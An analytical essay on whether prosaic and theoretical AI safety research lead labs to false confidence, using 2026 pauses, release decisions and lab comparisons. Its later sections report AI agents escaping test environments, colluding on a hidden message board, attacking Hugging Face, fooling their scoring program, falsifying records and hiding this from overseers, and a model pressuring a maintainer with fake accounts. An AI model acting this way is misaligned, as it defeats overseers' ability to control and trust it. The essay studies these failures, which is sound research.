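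Researchers would then ask whether good findings speed up releases more than bad ones slow them down. A well-calibrated company whose models pass four tests in five should already expect a pass when it sets a release date. Carlsmith's rule, that today's estimate should equal the expected average of tomorrow's, then implies that a failure should move the date four times as far as a pass does. If each pass brings the date forward by 5 days, each failure should push it back by 20, because 0.8 × 5 = 0.2 × 20. A company that moved the date by 5 days either way would bring the release forward by an average of 3 days per test without becoming any safer on balance. This assumes that the date moves in proportion to changes in the estimated risk. In practice, a delay also includes the time needed to repair the fault, and companies seldom reveal that they have brought a date forward.

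### ChatGPT and human feedback

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, after researchers had spent several years developing reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Much of that research began as alignment work, so some critics blame it for part of the boom that followed. Christiano, who worked on RLHF from 2017 to 2020, defended it in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He argued that RLHF still had little effect on companies' revenue, because imitation learning, in which a model copies good examples, worked nearly as well. He also argued that others would have developed RLHF anyway as it became more valuable. But he rejected any vague association between progress on RLHF and progress on alignment, which is the confusion that critics of prosaic research fear.

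One commenter on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* was baffled that anyone could think this just after ChatGPT's success. He estimated that ChatGPT had advanced AI capabilities as much as about $10 billion of extra investment would have, mostly thanks to human feedback. Christiano replied that supervised training on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect. He accepted the commenter's figures, by which $10 billion would add 2–5% to the $200–500 billion invested in AI worldwide, and guessed that this would bring AGI forward by one or two weeks. Overall, he thought not releasing ChatGPT would have slowed things down by one to four weeks.

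The commenter thought this money would speed up AGI three to five times as much as other AI investment, because more of it would go directly toward AGI. Multiplying Christiano's one or two weeks by that factor gives 3 to 10 weeks. Another participant argued that human feedback had therefore either made no difference, if others would have developed it anyway, or done harm. Christiano answered that doing something sooner matters a great deal, and that a negative effect has to be weighed against the positive ones.

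Two comparisons could help show how much human feedback contributed to ChatGPT's success. OpenAI trained an earlier model, text-davinci-002, on outputs that people rated highly, then used full reinforcement learning for its successor, which came out a few days before ChatGPT. Christiano considered the difference real but modest, though OpenAI may also have changed the underlying data. The commenter pointed to Sydney, the hostile Bing chatbot, which was apparently trained by the next-best method. He judged the chatbot economically unviable. Neither comparison isolates the effect of the technique, because ChatGPT was also free and easy to use.

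The dispute over ChatGPT's release is about how useful human feedback made the product, and ChatGPT is fairly good evidence that prosaic research can bring a release forward. To show that false confidence led to the earlier release, critics would need evidence that OpenAI's leaders underestimated some danger and would have waited if they had judged it correctly.

### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

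On 7 April 2026, Anthropic revealed that its unreleased Claude Mythos model had learned on its own to find and exploit security flaws in widely used software. Some of the flaws had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Anthropic restricted the model's release. In June, Amodei called Claude Mythos Preview perhaps the most emblematic example of AI's power and risks, and warned that such models could disrupt the financial sector, critical infrastructure and national security.

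In this documented case, a restriction followed a bad finding, which counts against the view that companies release models regardless of test results. It also supports the halt assumption, at least for dangers as easy to understand as this one. Executives don't need a theory of alignment to understand what criminals could do with a tool that breaks into ordinary software.

The reasons Amodei gave concern what the model can do, however, and are weak evidence on whether Anthropic was too confident in its alignment. Limiting a model to trusted customers makes misuse less likely, but it protects much less against the model itself behaving badly, which can happen during testing. By July a later version, Claude Mythos 5, had taken unauthorised actions in a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. Anthropic may also have had political reasons for caution. Semafor reported that the model's capabilities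 drew regulatory scrutiny and that the Pentagon affirmed a ban on it in September.

### OpenAI's pauses

In the summer of 2026, after its agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI left an unusually full record of its decisions in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and *Path to Astra* (2026). Kahn (2026) reported what happened next in *OpenAI pauses training a second time*.

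| Finding | Decision |
|---|---|
| 20 July: OpenAI discovers the attack | Late July: two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release |
| 7 August: a new model, Astra, may have "Critical" hacking abilities | OpenAI pauses work on Astra that does not meet stricter security rules |
| August: new safety and security requirements are in place | 28 August: a large training run, on hold until then, restarts |
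| 1 September: OpenAI reports that Astra is its most aligned model so far | 3 September: release begins |
| 20 September: an agent under test gets round network restrictions and reaches a public chatbot | By 25 September: second pause in training the most advanced models |

OpenAI's explanations for the first pause are hard to code. Altman said that the Hugging Face breach had forced the company to stop training. But according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", and also cited Astra's abilities. OpenAI's conclusion about Astra can't have caused the first pause, which began earlier, but it can explain the later restrictions on Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) says OpenAI's own Preparedness Framework required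 those restrictions.

The restart on 28 August is the best evidence of false confidence in these four cases. OpenAI believed its new controls were good enough to resume, but 23 days later an agent got past them, and OpenAI paused again until it could confirm that it had fixed the weakness. That the same leaders paused once they knew about the weakness suggests they would not have restarted had they known about it in August. But by late September OpenAI had also admitted to dozens of other incidents, some involving government websites, and public pressure might have forced a second pause whatever its leaders believed. Their mistake was also mainly about containment, meaning the barriers around the model, so it only partly supports the charge against prosaic alignment research.

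Astra's release fits the charge more closely, because OpenAI cited an alignment result. In one test, the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol had tried to attack surrounding security systems 56% of the time, and Astra never did. OpenAI began to release Astra two days after publishing this, first to selected organisations and then more widely, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Six days after that, the company added a warning to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. The order of events suggests that the good result brought the release forward but doesn't show it, because nobody outside OpenAI knows when it would have released Astra after a worse result.

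OpenAI released Astra without solving every problem it could see. The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* criticised the company for selling a model that, by OpenAI's own account, sometimes tries to evade oversight. The halt assumption held for Astra's hacking abilities, since OpenAI delayed the release until it had stronger safeguards, and Dai's argument still applies to problems of that kind. The assumption failed for Astra's attempts to avoid monitoring. Solving that problem would not have brought the release forward, because OpenAI released the model without a solution.

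OpenAI clearly spends resources responding to bad findings. It estimated that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) reports that OpenAI also moved 5–10% of its computing resources away from training. SmarterX's *OpenAI pauses frontier AI training* quotes Altman's prediction that "confidence in safety" would "increasingly set the pace of AI progress". If he is right, companies will respond more to safety findings, and overconfident readings of them will do more damage than when competition alone set the pace.

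### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, a sequel to his September call for a slowdown. He announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him explaining that Anthropic had decided to require better alignment and security than it had at the time. Amodei said that no incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the delay.

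On one reading, this is strong evidence against the charge. Anthropic's leaders fund much prosaic research and often publish encouraging results from it, yet they held back though no scandal forced them to. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff from training and running models to work such as alignment. Even if they all returned after six weeks, that would be over 11 person-years of extra work. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, adds that Anthropic will extend the delay if necessary. It will also wait 14 days, as an experiment, before using each new frontier model for research that makes later models more capable.

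The other reading is that the delay is small and rests on the belief that Anthropic can build advanced AI safely. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) gives the AI Futures Project's median estimate that the six-week delay to pretraining postpones dangerous capabilities by only 2 to 3 days, or 5–7% of the six weeks, because research continues in the meantime. He thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The 14-day wait would have a larger effect if Anthropic kept to it throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research. Lifland expects it would then delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

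It is hard to tell how much the delay hurt Anthropic. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had finished pretraining one group of models and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that a whistleblower would probably expose a fake pause. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day. Investors evidently didn't react badly to the announcement, though one day's price, less than two weeks after the company went public, may reflect other news.

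Amodei wrote that stopping AI development was "infeasible and undesirable". He did not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, he expected great benefits, and he believed safe AI was possible. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He also thought the right choices could make the risks "very small". Lifland objects that making them that small would take many years of slowdown. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so the slowdown would probably also require international coordination, which Amodei's essay rarely mentions. Lifland does not think researchers are a year or two away from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even with AI's help.

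*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing, that competence and moderate caution will be enough. Mowshowitz grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems. He and Amodei could therefore agree about every current test result and still disagree about whether those results are much evidence about superintelligence.

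The most important belief may be about Anthropic's advantage over its rivals. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post supposed that things have an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic builds advanced AI quickly and a 60% chance if someone else does. If we also assume that Anthropic would otherwise finish first and that things would certainly go well if everyone stopped, stopping alone makes sense only when it has at least a 50% chance of persuading everyone else to stop, because 0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 60% = 80%. If Anthropic's real chance of success is 65%, a 12.5% chance of persuading the others is enough. Leaders who put the overall risk as high as 20% may therefore seem worried enough but still race because they are too confident in their own company's methods.

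Better evidence should come in January. The first reading will look much stronger if Anthropic publishes the standard it wanted to reach, lets outsiders check whether it has met it, and waits longer if it has not. If training starts on time without such a standard, the delay will be hard to distinguish from an ordinary gap between training runs. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, had already told Nolan that the summer's pauses were a good first step, but that the industry needed predictable and verifiable pacing rather than ad hoc decisions.

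### Grants, jobs and arguments about regulation

Theoretical research rarely determines whether a company can release a model. The comparable decisions for theoretical research are about funding, jobs and policy, such as a funder awarding a grant, a researcher changing jobs or an official opposing a limit on AI. A fair record would include each of these decisions and any promise or result that preceded it.

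Grant records are incomplete in the same way, because foundations usually publish the grants they make but not the ones they refuse. Even a complete list would not show what else the money would have paid for. For example, LawZero's roughly $35 million harmfully displaced other alignment research only if its donors would otherwise have funded more useful work on current systems, rather than given the money to a hospital or kept it.

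Funders could measure displacement by comparing applicants whose theoretical projects narrowly won a grant with those whose projects narrowly missed one. The two groups should be similar, so a later difference in what they work on probably comes from the grant. Suppose 40 of 100 narrowly rejected applicants move to prosaic safety work, compared with 10 of 100 funded ones. Theory grants would then keep about 30 of every 100 recipients out of prosaic safety work. If the rejected applicants mostly take jobs outside AI safety, the critics' complaint is much weaker. This method would not show whether the grants also made the funders complacent. Testing that would require asking funders about their beliefs or tracking their other grants.

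Researchers' career decisions can also go the opposite way from what critics of moonshots expect. Garriga-Alonso, for example, moved away from speculative work because prosaic research had produced encouraging results.

None of the public statements about these four cases cites a promised theoretical solution as a reason not to slow down. Bengio and MIRI don't cite one either, and both argue for restraint. MIRI was slow to start doing so, but that is different from opposing a slowdown.

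The companies come closest to making such an argument. Lifland calls their plans to use AI to speed up safety research "nebulous", and one such plan is Leike's hope that a trustworthy model will work out how to align superintelligence. Like a moonshot, this plan offers a future solution, although prosaic researchers propose it and cite present results in its favour. If it persuades leaders to continue, critics of moonshots are right that people take comfort from a distant solution, but they have blamed moonshot researchers for an effect that prosaic researchers produced.

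A theoretical promise could still weaken support for a slowdown without anyone citing it. An official who is reassured by it may not propose a rule, and doesn't have to explain why. Opponents of a slowdown can also use easier arguments, such as competition with China and the benefits of AI.

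## Comparisons between laboratories

Comparing laboratories might show what a laboratory would have done without its safety research, which its own record can't show. If prosaic research breeds false confidence, people at the laboratories that do the most of it should be the least worried.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" statement

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies warned in a public statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, that AI systems which automate AI research might speed up development beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They argued that competition keeps companies and countries from slowing down alone, and they asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to pace automated AI research. The statement makes it possible to count some of the people at each company who share this worry.

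In *Pacing the Frontier*, the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) copied the list of signatories on 28 July, the day the statement came out. By then 1,134 people had signed, 267 of them anonymously. Anthropic employed 533 of the signatories, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62.

These counts mean little until we divide them by staff numbers. The best staff figure comes from Anthropic's share prospectus, which gives 5,300 employees at the end of September, as reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026). Revelio Labs' *How many employees does Anthropic have?* estimates 4,747 for June. For OpenAI and Google, Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes Andrew Trask's LinkedIn counts. His count for OpenAI looks too high, because the company's year-end target is only 8,000, according to Semafor's *OpenAI to nearly double headcount this year* (2026).

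| Laboratory | Signatories | Staff | Share who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 5,300 (prospectus) | 10.1% |
| Anthropic | 533 | 4,747 (Revelio Labs) | 11.2% |
| Anthropic | 533 | 5,567 (LinkedIn) | 9.6% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 10,473 (LinkedIn) | 3.2% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 8,000 (year-end target) | 4.1% |
| Google | 191 | 10,219 (LinkedIn) | 1.9% |

Anthropic leads OpenAI whichever figures we use. To nearly double to 8,000 staff, OpenAI must have started with slightly more than 4,000, so its share would be about 8% even if it had hired nobody between March and July. Google's share is less reliable because its signatories include people from other parts of the company, such as Google Cloud, whom the LinkedIn count may leave out. Meta's signatories also include people from other parts of the company, such as a content producer and a virtual-reality engineer, and we have no suitable staff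 figure to divide by.

Anthropic is known for its prosaic research, so the pattern seems to count against the charge, but that reputation can't replace a count of alignment researchers at each company, and signing is only a crude measure of the risk people state. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, said they wanted the option of a pause rather than a pause itself. Someone could sign for that reason whether they put the risk of catastrophe at 3% or 90%.

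Signing was also easier at some companies than at others. Amodei signed, Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement, and Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape its wording, according to Axios. Equally worried people at a company without such encouragement may not have signed. Mowshowitz suspects that the organisers concentrated on senior staff, in which case the counts partly reflect whom they approached.

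A signatory who is worried can still have false confidence if the evidence supports a higher estimate of the risk. Nate Soares of MIRI objected that the signatories wanted time to "develop security measures". He thought this would leave readers "feeling like the problem is tractable to normal techniques".

Anthropic's high share of signatories didn't determine how the company would behave either. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the October prospectus as playing down the danger and ruling out a slowdown by Anthropic alone. On his reading, the core of Anthropic's business plan was to have AI build better AI, and the company expected to lose to its rivals otherwise. A month later, Anthropic announced that it had delayed its next training run without waiting for anyone else.

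### Why worried people end up together

The comparison between Anthropic and OpenAI is hard to interpret because people choose where to work. Nolan notes that many of Anthropic's employees joined for its safety mission. They were probably more worried than the average OpenAI recruit before they saw any of Anthropic's results.

This selection can badly mislead. Suppose 16% of new recruits at one laboratory would sign a statement like this one, compared with 4% at another. Some of these would-be signatories then find their employer's alignment research reassuring, and the shares fall to 10% and 3%. The first laboratory still has more than three times as many signatories per employee, although its research reassured six people in every hundred and the other's reassured only one.

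A few signers are known to have moved from one company to another. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) names Jan Leike, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and Todor Markov among the people who had left OpenAI that year, and all three signed in 2026 as Anthropic employees. Three people hardly affect a total of 533, but the same sorting happens, unrecorded, whenever a worried graduate turns down one company for another. Departures also affect the count. Jacob Coxon signed as an Anthropic employee in July and resigned in September, so a count in October would have missed one of the most alarmed people who had worked there.

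A survey could avoid much of this problem by asking recruits for their risk estimates in their first week and again two years later, even if they had left by then. Researchers would then compare how much the estimates changed at each laboratory, so differences in recruits' initial estimates would matter less.

### Difference in differences

Economists apply the same idea to organisations and call it difference in differences. They measure how much an outcome changed in organisations where some event took place, and subtract the change over the same period in organisations where it did not.

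Suppose laboratory A closes its safety team and its testing period falls from 20 weeks to 14. Laboratory B keeps its team, and its testing period falls from 20 weeks to 16. The estimated effect of the closure is (14 − 20) − (16 − 20) = −2 weeks. B lost four weeks without closing its team, perhaps because of faster testing tools or a more competitive market. Someone who looked only at A would have attributed all six weeks to the closure.

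The calculation assumes that, without the closure, A's testing period would have changed by as much as B's. This can fail in several ways:

- A may already have been cutting faster. If its testing period had fallen by three weeks in the previous year and B's by two, one of the two extra weeks probably has nothing to do with the closure.
- B may hire the people A has lost. If they persuade B to keep a week of testing that it would have dropped, B would otherwise have fallen to 15 weeks, and the true effect is −1.
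- B may have to keep up with A. If A's faster releases cost B a week of testing, B would otherwise have stayed at 17 weeks, and the true effect is −3.

Whether closing a safety team slows or speeds up releases helps test the charge that prosaic research breeds false confidence. If safety teams mainly reassure leaders, closing one should slow releases, because leaders no longer get reassuring results. If safety teams mainly restrain leaders by finding faults, closing one should speed up releases. The time before release fell by an extra two weeks at Laboratory A, which fits the second explanation.

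Slower releases after a company closes a safety team, however, would not prove that the team's work had reassured leaders. Goldman reports that researchers who were mainly concerned with future systems devised some of the most effective ways of controlling today's models. A company that closes their team might release its next model later only because the model behaves worse and customers would complain. Faster releases are also ambiguous, because leaders who have already decided to hurry may close a safety team for that reason. A useful study therefore needs evidence of what leaders believed before and after the closure, as well as release dates.

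### The closure of OpenAI's Superalignment team

A real event of this kind happened at OpenAI in May 2024. The company had set up its Superalignment team the previous July to work out how to control AI much more capable than people, and had promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the team, resigned in the same week. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reports that OpenAI then told the remaining members, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them.

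Data on testing time cover OpenAI at only a few dates. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* relays a Financial Times report that testers had six months for GPT-4 in 2023 but only days for new models two years later. Most of this fall seems to have come before the team closed, so it is weak evidence that the closure removed a restraint. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed its tests of GPT-4o into a single week before launching it that May, a few days before the closure. Automated tests can also do in a day what used to take weeks, so a shorter period need not mean proportionally less testing. To estimate the closure's effect, a researcher would also need figures for a rival over the same years.

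Public release dates allow a rough calculation. Excluding small versions, OpenAI released two main models in the year before the closure (GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o) and four in the year after (o1, GPT-4.5, GPT-4.1 and o3). Anthropic released three in each year. The difference in differences is (4 − 2) − (3 − 3), or two extra releases a year, which is consistent with the team having restrained releases. However, Anthropic released Claude 4 five days after the second year ended, and counting it would halve the effect. Anthropic is also a poor comparison because it hired Leike and some of his colleagues. One event and a handful of releases cannot support much of a conclusion.

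The evidence on stated risk is weakest. When OpenAI announced the team, it wrote that it had no solution for controlling a superintelligence. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September 2026 that no laboratory had solved alignment well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. Neither statement includes a probability, and the second came two years after the team closed, with new models and incidents in between. The statements don't suggest that OpenAI's leaders thought the problem was solved at either date.

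Any staff surveys from the period would need careful interpretation, because departures can change the average answer. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Goldman that about 30 people had worked on the safety of advanced AI there and only about 16 remained by August 2024. If the 14 who left put the risk at 50% and the 16 who stayed put it at 20%, the staff average would fall from 34% to 20% without anybody changing their mind.

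It is also unclear what OpenAI removed, and when. Kahn's sources agreed that the team never received close to the computing power it had been promised, and that managers routinely refused its requests for more. Five said the shortage worsened after the board's failed attempt to dismiss Altman in November 2023, while another said it had existed from the start. The team may therefore have lost much of its influence well before it closed. Its work also didn't disappear after the closure. Gizmodo's *OpenAI reportedly dissolves its existential AI risk team* (2024) says other research groups were to absorb it, and some members went on to similar projects. In October 2024, less than a year after the first closure, OpenAI also broke up its AGI Readiness team, which advised on how well the company and the world were prepared for advanced AI.

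The closure of the Superalignment team also doesn't separate the two camps, because OpenAI shifted from one sort of prosaic research towards another. The team thought about future systems but mostly experimented on existing ones. In its best-known experiments, a weaker model supervised a stronger one. After Leike resigned, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described an approach with more testing of models under development and less theory about future ones. Critics of prosaic research would worry more about this approach, because it produces clean results on models that are about to go on sale.

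In November 2026, Anthropic made a change in the opposite direction by moving technical staff to alignment and similar work. If safety researchers mainly act as a restraint, Anthropic's models should spend longer in testing in 2027 than changes at its rivals would suggest. But Anthropic's leaders also decided to delay training when they moved the staff, and OpenAI had shifted computing power away from training a few months earlier, so it will be hard to attribute any difference between the companies to the extra researchers.

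### What seat-belt laws had that AI lacks

Research on car safety faced a similar problem and partly solved it. In the late 1960s the US government began to require seat belts, padded dashboards and other protection in new cars. In *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation*, the economist Sam Peltzman (1975) argued that drivers had offset these rules almost completely. Engineering studies implied that road deaths would have been 20% higher without the devices. Peltzman used data from the years before the rules to predict how many people would have died without them, and found that actual deaths were no lower. National figures over time suggested that there were fewer deaths inside cars but more pedestrian deaths and non-fatal accidents, as one would expect if protected drivers took more risks.

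The rules applied to the whole country at once, so Peltzman had no group of unaffected drivers to compare over time. He adjusted for income, drinking, speed and the number of young drivers, but if any other cause of accidents grew in the same years, he would still have attributed its effect to the rules. A study of OpenAI alone has the same weakness.

Later laws requiring people to wear seat belts made a better test possible. New York's came into force in December 1984, and other states followed at different times. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities*, compared the states and Washington, DC, from 1983 to 1997. In any year, states that had not yet changed their law showed roughly what would have happened in the others without a new law.

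Comparing places where many people wore seat belts with places where few did could mislead, because people may buckle up more where the roads are dangerous. This is the same selection problem as with Anthropic's signatories. Seat belt laws helped because they changed belt use for a reason other than each driver's sense of danger. Use rose by about 11 percentage points where police could fine a driver only after stopping the car for something else, and by about 22 where they could stop it for the missing belt.

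Cohen and Einav found that wearing seat belts reduced deaths among people in cars, though by less than the government had estimated. If belts made drivers careless, more pedestrians, cyclists and others outside the car should have died, since belts don't protect them. Cohen and Einav found no significant increase in these deaths. Drivers may still have compensated a little, as the Munich taxi drivers seemed to do with their better brakes, but not enough to cancel the benefit.

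Cohen and Einav could compare 51 jurisdictions over 15 years, with about 40,000 road deaths a year to count. There are far fewer AI laboratories to compare. If one of five laboratories closed a safety team and then sped up more than the other four, the probability of that happening by chance would be 1 in 5. If three of six closed their teams and all three sped up more than the rest, it would be 1 in 20. Researchers can count releases and incidents, but no laboratory has had a catastrophe, and researchers would not want to wait for enough catastrophes to compare.

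State legislatures also imposed the laws on drivers, whereas a laboratory's leaders decide for themselves whether to close a safety team. Governments have intervened in AI, but so far not in a way that helps this comparison. Nolan reports that in 2026 the Trump administration made Anthropic suspend two models for several weeks and made OpenAI delay the full release of another. Those orders affected when customers could use the models but did not change the amount of safety research.

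Laboratories affect one another much more than states do. A seat-belt law in Indiana doesn't make drivers in Ohio speed up, but a company may shorten its tests because a rival has just released a model. Companies also read each other's papers. If a reassuring alignment result from one laboratory leads all of them to cut testing by two weeks, the difference in differences is zero, even though the result made them all less careful. The Hugging Face breach probably made them more careful, since it alarmed people at every company a week before the statement came out.

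Comparing laboratories can't test the charge that moonshots breed false confidence, because MIRI and LawZero have no leading models to release or withhold, and no laboratory that releases leading models is devoted to fundamental research. Companies' models differ in how often they cheat on tests, but those differences don't show what anyone believes about the models.

A government could make the comparison more reliable by requiring outside safety evaluations and drawing lots to decide which companies start first. With only five or six companies, the result would still be uncertain, but they could not choose when to start. Researchers would also need to track a precaution that the safety work does not make less necessary. Protection against model theft might serve, because a thief who can retrain a model would find a well-behaved one as useful as a badly behaved one. If companies spent less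 on that protection after a good alignment result, though neither the threat of theft nor the cost of security had fallen, the result would have made them careless about a danger it did not reduce.

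## Safety assessments and forecasts checked against events

To find out whether people's confidence was justified, we have to compare what they wrote about a model, or forecast about AI, with what happened afterwards. Signatures and release dates show only how worried people are and what they do. Part of this comparison is now possible because AI agents got out of test environments at OpenAI and Anthropic in the summer of 2026.

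### What a clean test supports

Suppose a model behaves well in all of *n* tests. If the tests are independent and the model fails at a rate *r*, the chance of a clean record is (1 − *r*) multiplied by itself *n* times. That chance drops to 5% when *r* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. At 95% confidence, then, a clean record shows only that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983) explained this rule to doctors in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*

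A model that passes a thousand tests without a failure could still have a failure rate of 0.3%. At that rate, it would fail 3,000 times a day if it did a million tasks a day. To show that it fails less than once a day, its developer would need about three million tests without a failure.

A large set of tests can also provide less evidence than its size suggests. If a developer runs 50 scenarios 20 times each, and the model always responds to a scenario in the same way, the thousand tests count as only 50, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises to 6%. If the model instead recognises 90% of the thousand tests and always behaves well in those, only the other 100 are evidence of how it behaves unobserved, and the bound is 3%. If it recognises all of them, the tests can't put a bound on how often it fails when unobserved.

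The bound applies only to situations like those in the tests, as OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) illustrates. The company's agents broke out while attempting a set of 898 hacking tasks, 198 of which none of its models had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on an unauthorised message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as one of the other 700. A developer who had tested the same agents only on solvable tasks might have seen very little trouble, and the bound would not have covered the impossible ones.

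Agents can also influence one another, so their failures are not independent. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined 533 agents that were active on the message board during the attack on Hugging Face and found that over 90% quickly joined in. Testing one agent alone can't show what it will do when hundreds of others are already misbehaving.

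### What OpenAI knew before the breach

Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files within a week. About 700 of them took part in the attack. Most did so to learn how to fool the program that scored their work. Many recognised that they had gone beyond their task, but according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), only a handful considered alerting OpenAI, and none did. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company learned of the breach a week after it happened.

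There had been earlier signs. According to OpenAI, agents began leaving each other messages during training on 12 May, and in late May an internal team noticed the messages and some unauthorised internet access. The leaders who dealt with a security incident on 5 July did not know about the message board or understand what it meant. Their staff fixed the weaknesses they had found and testing resumed, but by 8 July the agents had a new message board.

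Published texts had also given reasons for doubt. *OpenAI models escaped a cyber test* notes that OpenAI had previously seen a long-running model bypass security controls to complete a task. In May 2026 METR published its Frontier Risk Report, which drew on internal models and unpublished information supplied by Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, the report documented 44 cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, including escapes from test environments and attempts to cover their tracks. OpenAI therefore had good evidence that agents sometimes did such things, but not that they would do them hundreds of times.

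The size of OpenAI's confidence gap depends on what counts as available evidence. After the breach, the company searched its training records with improved monitoring tools and found that complex cheating and unauthorised communication had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model involved. The warranted risk in early July was already high if unread records count, but if only the evidence that leaders had seen counts, the gap was smaller and their main mistake was not checking the records. It seems fair to hold a company responsible for records it owns, but the improved tools relied partly on hindsight.

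None of this shows that alignment research caused the overconfidence. OpenAI used weaker safeguards in these tests than in its products because it wanted to measure what the models could do, and it does not cite a reassuring alignment result as a reason in its account. The leaders' mistake was mostly about containment, as it was with the later restart on 28 August. But Daniel Alabi, an engineering professor at the University of Illinois, also criticized how OpenAI judged the model itself. *When the sandbox won't hold* (Ramesh, 2026) reports his view that the company relied on an assessment of the model's intent made at the start of the test, and should have reassessed the model each time it gained a new ability.

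The outside investigation had limits too. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, which could remove unpublished information from their report, and they did not assess the company's safeguards. The agents had falsified entries in about 7% of the records the investigators evaluated, mostly in small and obvious trials. Leaving out those records would not solve the problem, because a developer can count a test as clean only if it can trust the record, and an agent that has misbehaved has the most reason to falsify it.

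### Anthropic's assessments of its own incidents

Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during security tests. It had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic judged the models' behaviour misaligned because they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in these four cases.

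A separate incident was worse in this respect. During a July test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. Anthropic called this "a severe form of dishonesty" in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (October 2026).

These models may have behaved badly because they thought they were being tested and nobody could get hurt, whereas researchers had mostly worried that thinking so might make a model behave well. The institute replayed its scenario to check this explanation. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) reports that telling the model the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks, even though the model often said, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful. Believing in a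 simulation therefore does not seem to explain the behaviour. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so their better results are harder to interpret.

Earlier system cards, the reports Anthropic publishes with its models, had described a milder form of recklessness. The company calls it "overeagerness", in which a model uses credentials it shouldn't or crosses a security boundary to finish a task. Close readers of the cards had reason to expect some trouble of this kind. But the best-known warnings concerned earlier models, so we can't score them as predictions about Mythos 5.

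### Who expected the 2026 incidents

Mowshowitz called the breach "exactly what has been predicted" in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026), after the investigators had published their findings. Such claims are easy to make afterwards, so we should credit only people who made the prediction in writing beforehand.

In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (2022), Cotra argued that training could teach models to get high scores by deceiving the people who train them, and eventually to seize control. Yet in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), Cotra admits to having been badly wrong at the start of the investigation about what had happened at OpenAI. Cotra had assumed that only a few agents had escaped, that they rarely communicated, and that they wanted to steal answers. Cotra was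 also surprised that agents risked failing their own tasks to help the group and worked so hard to tamper with their records.

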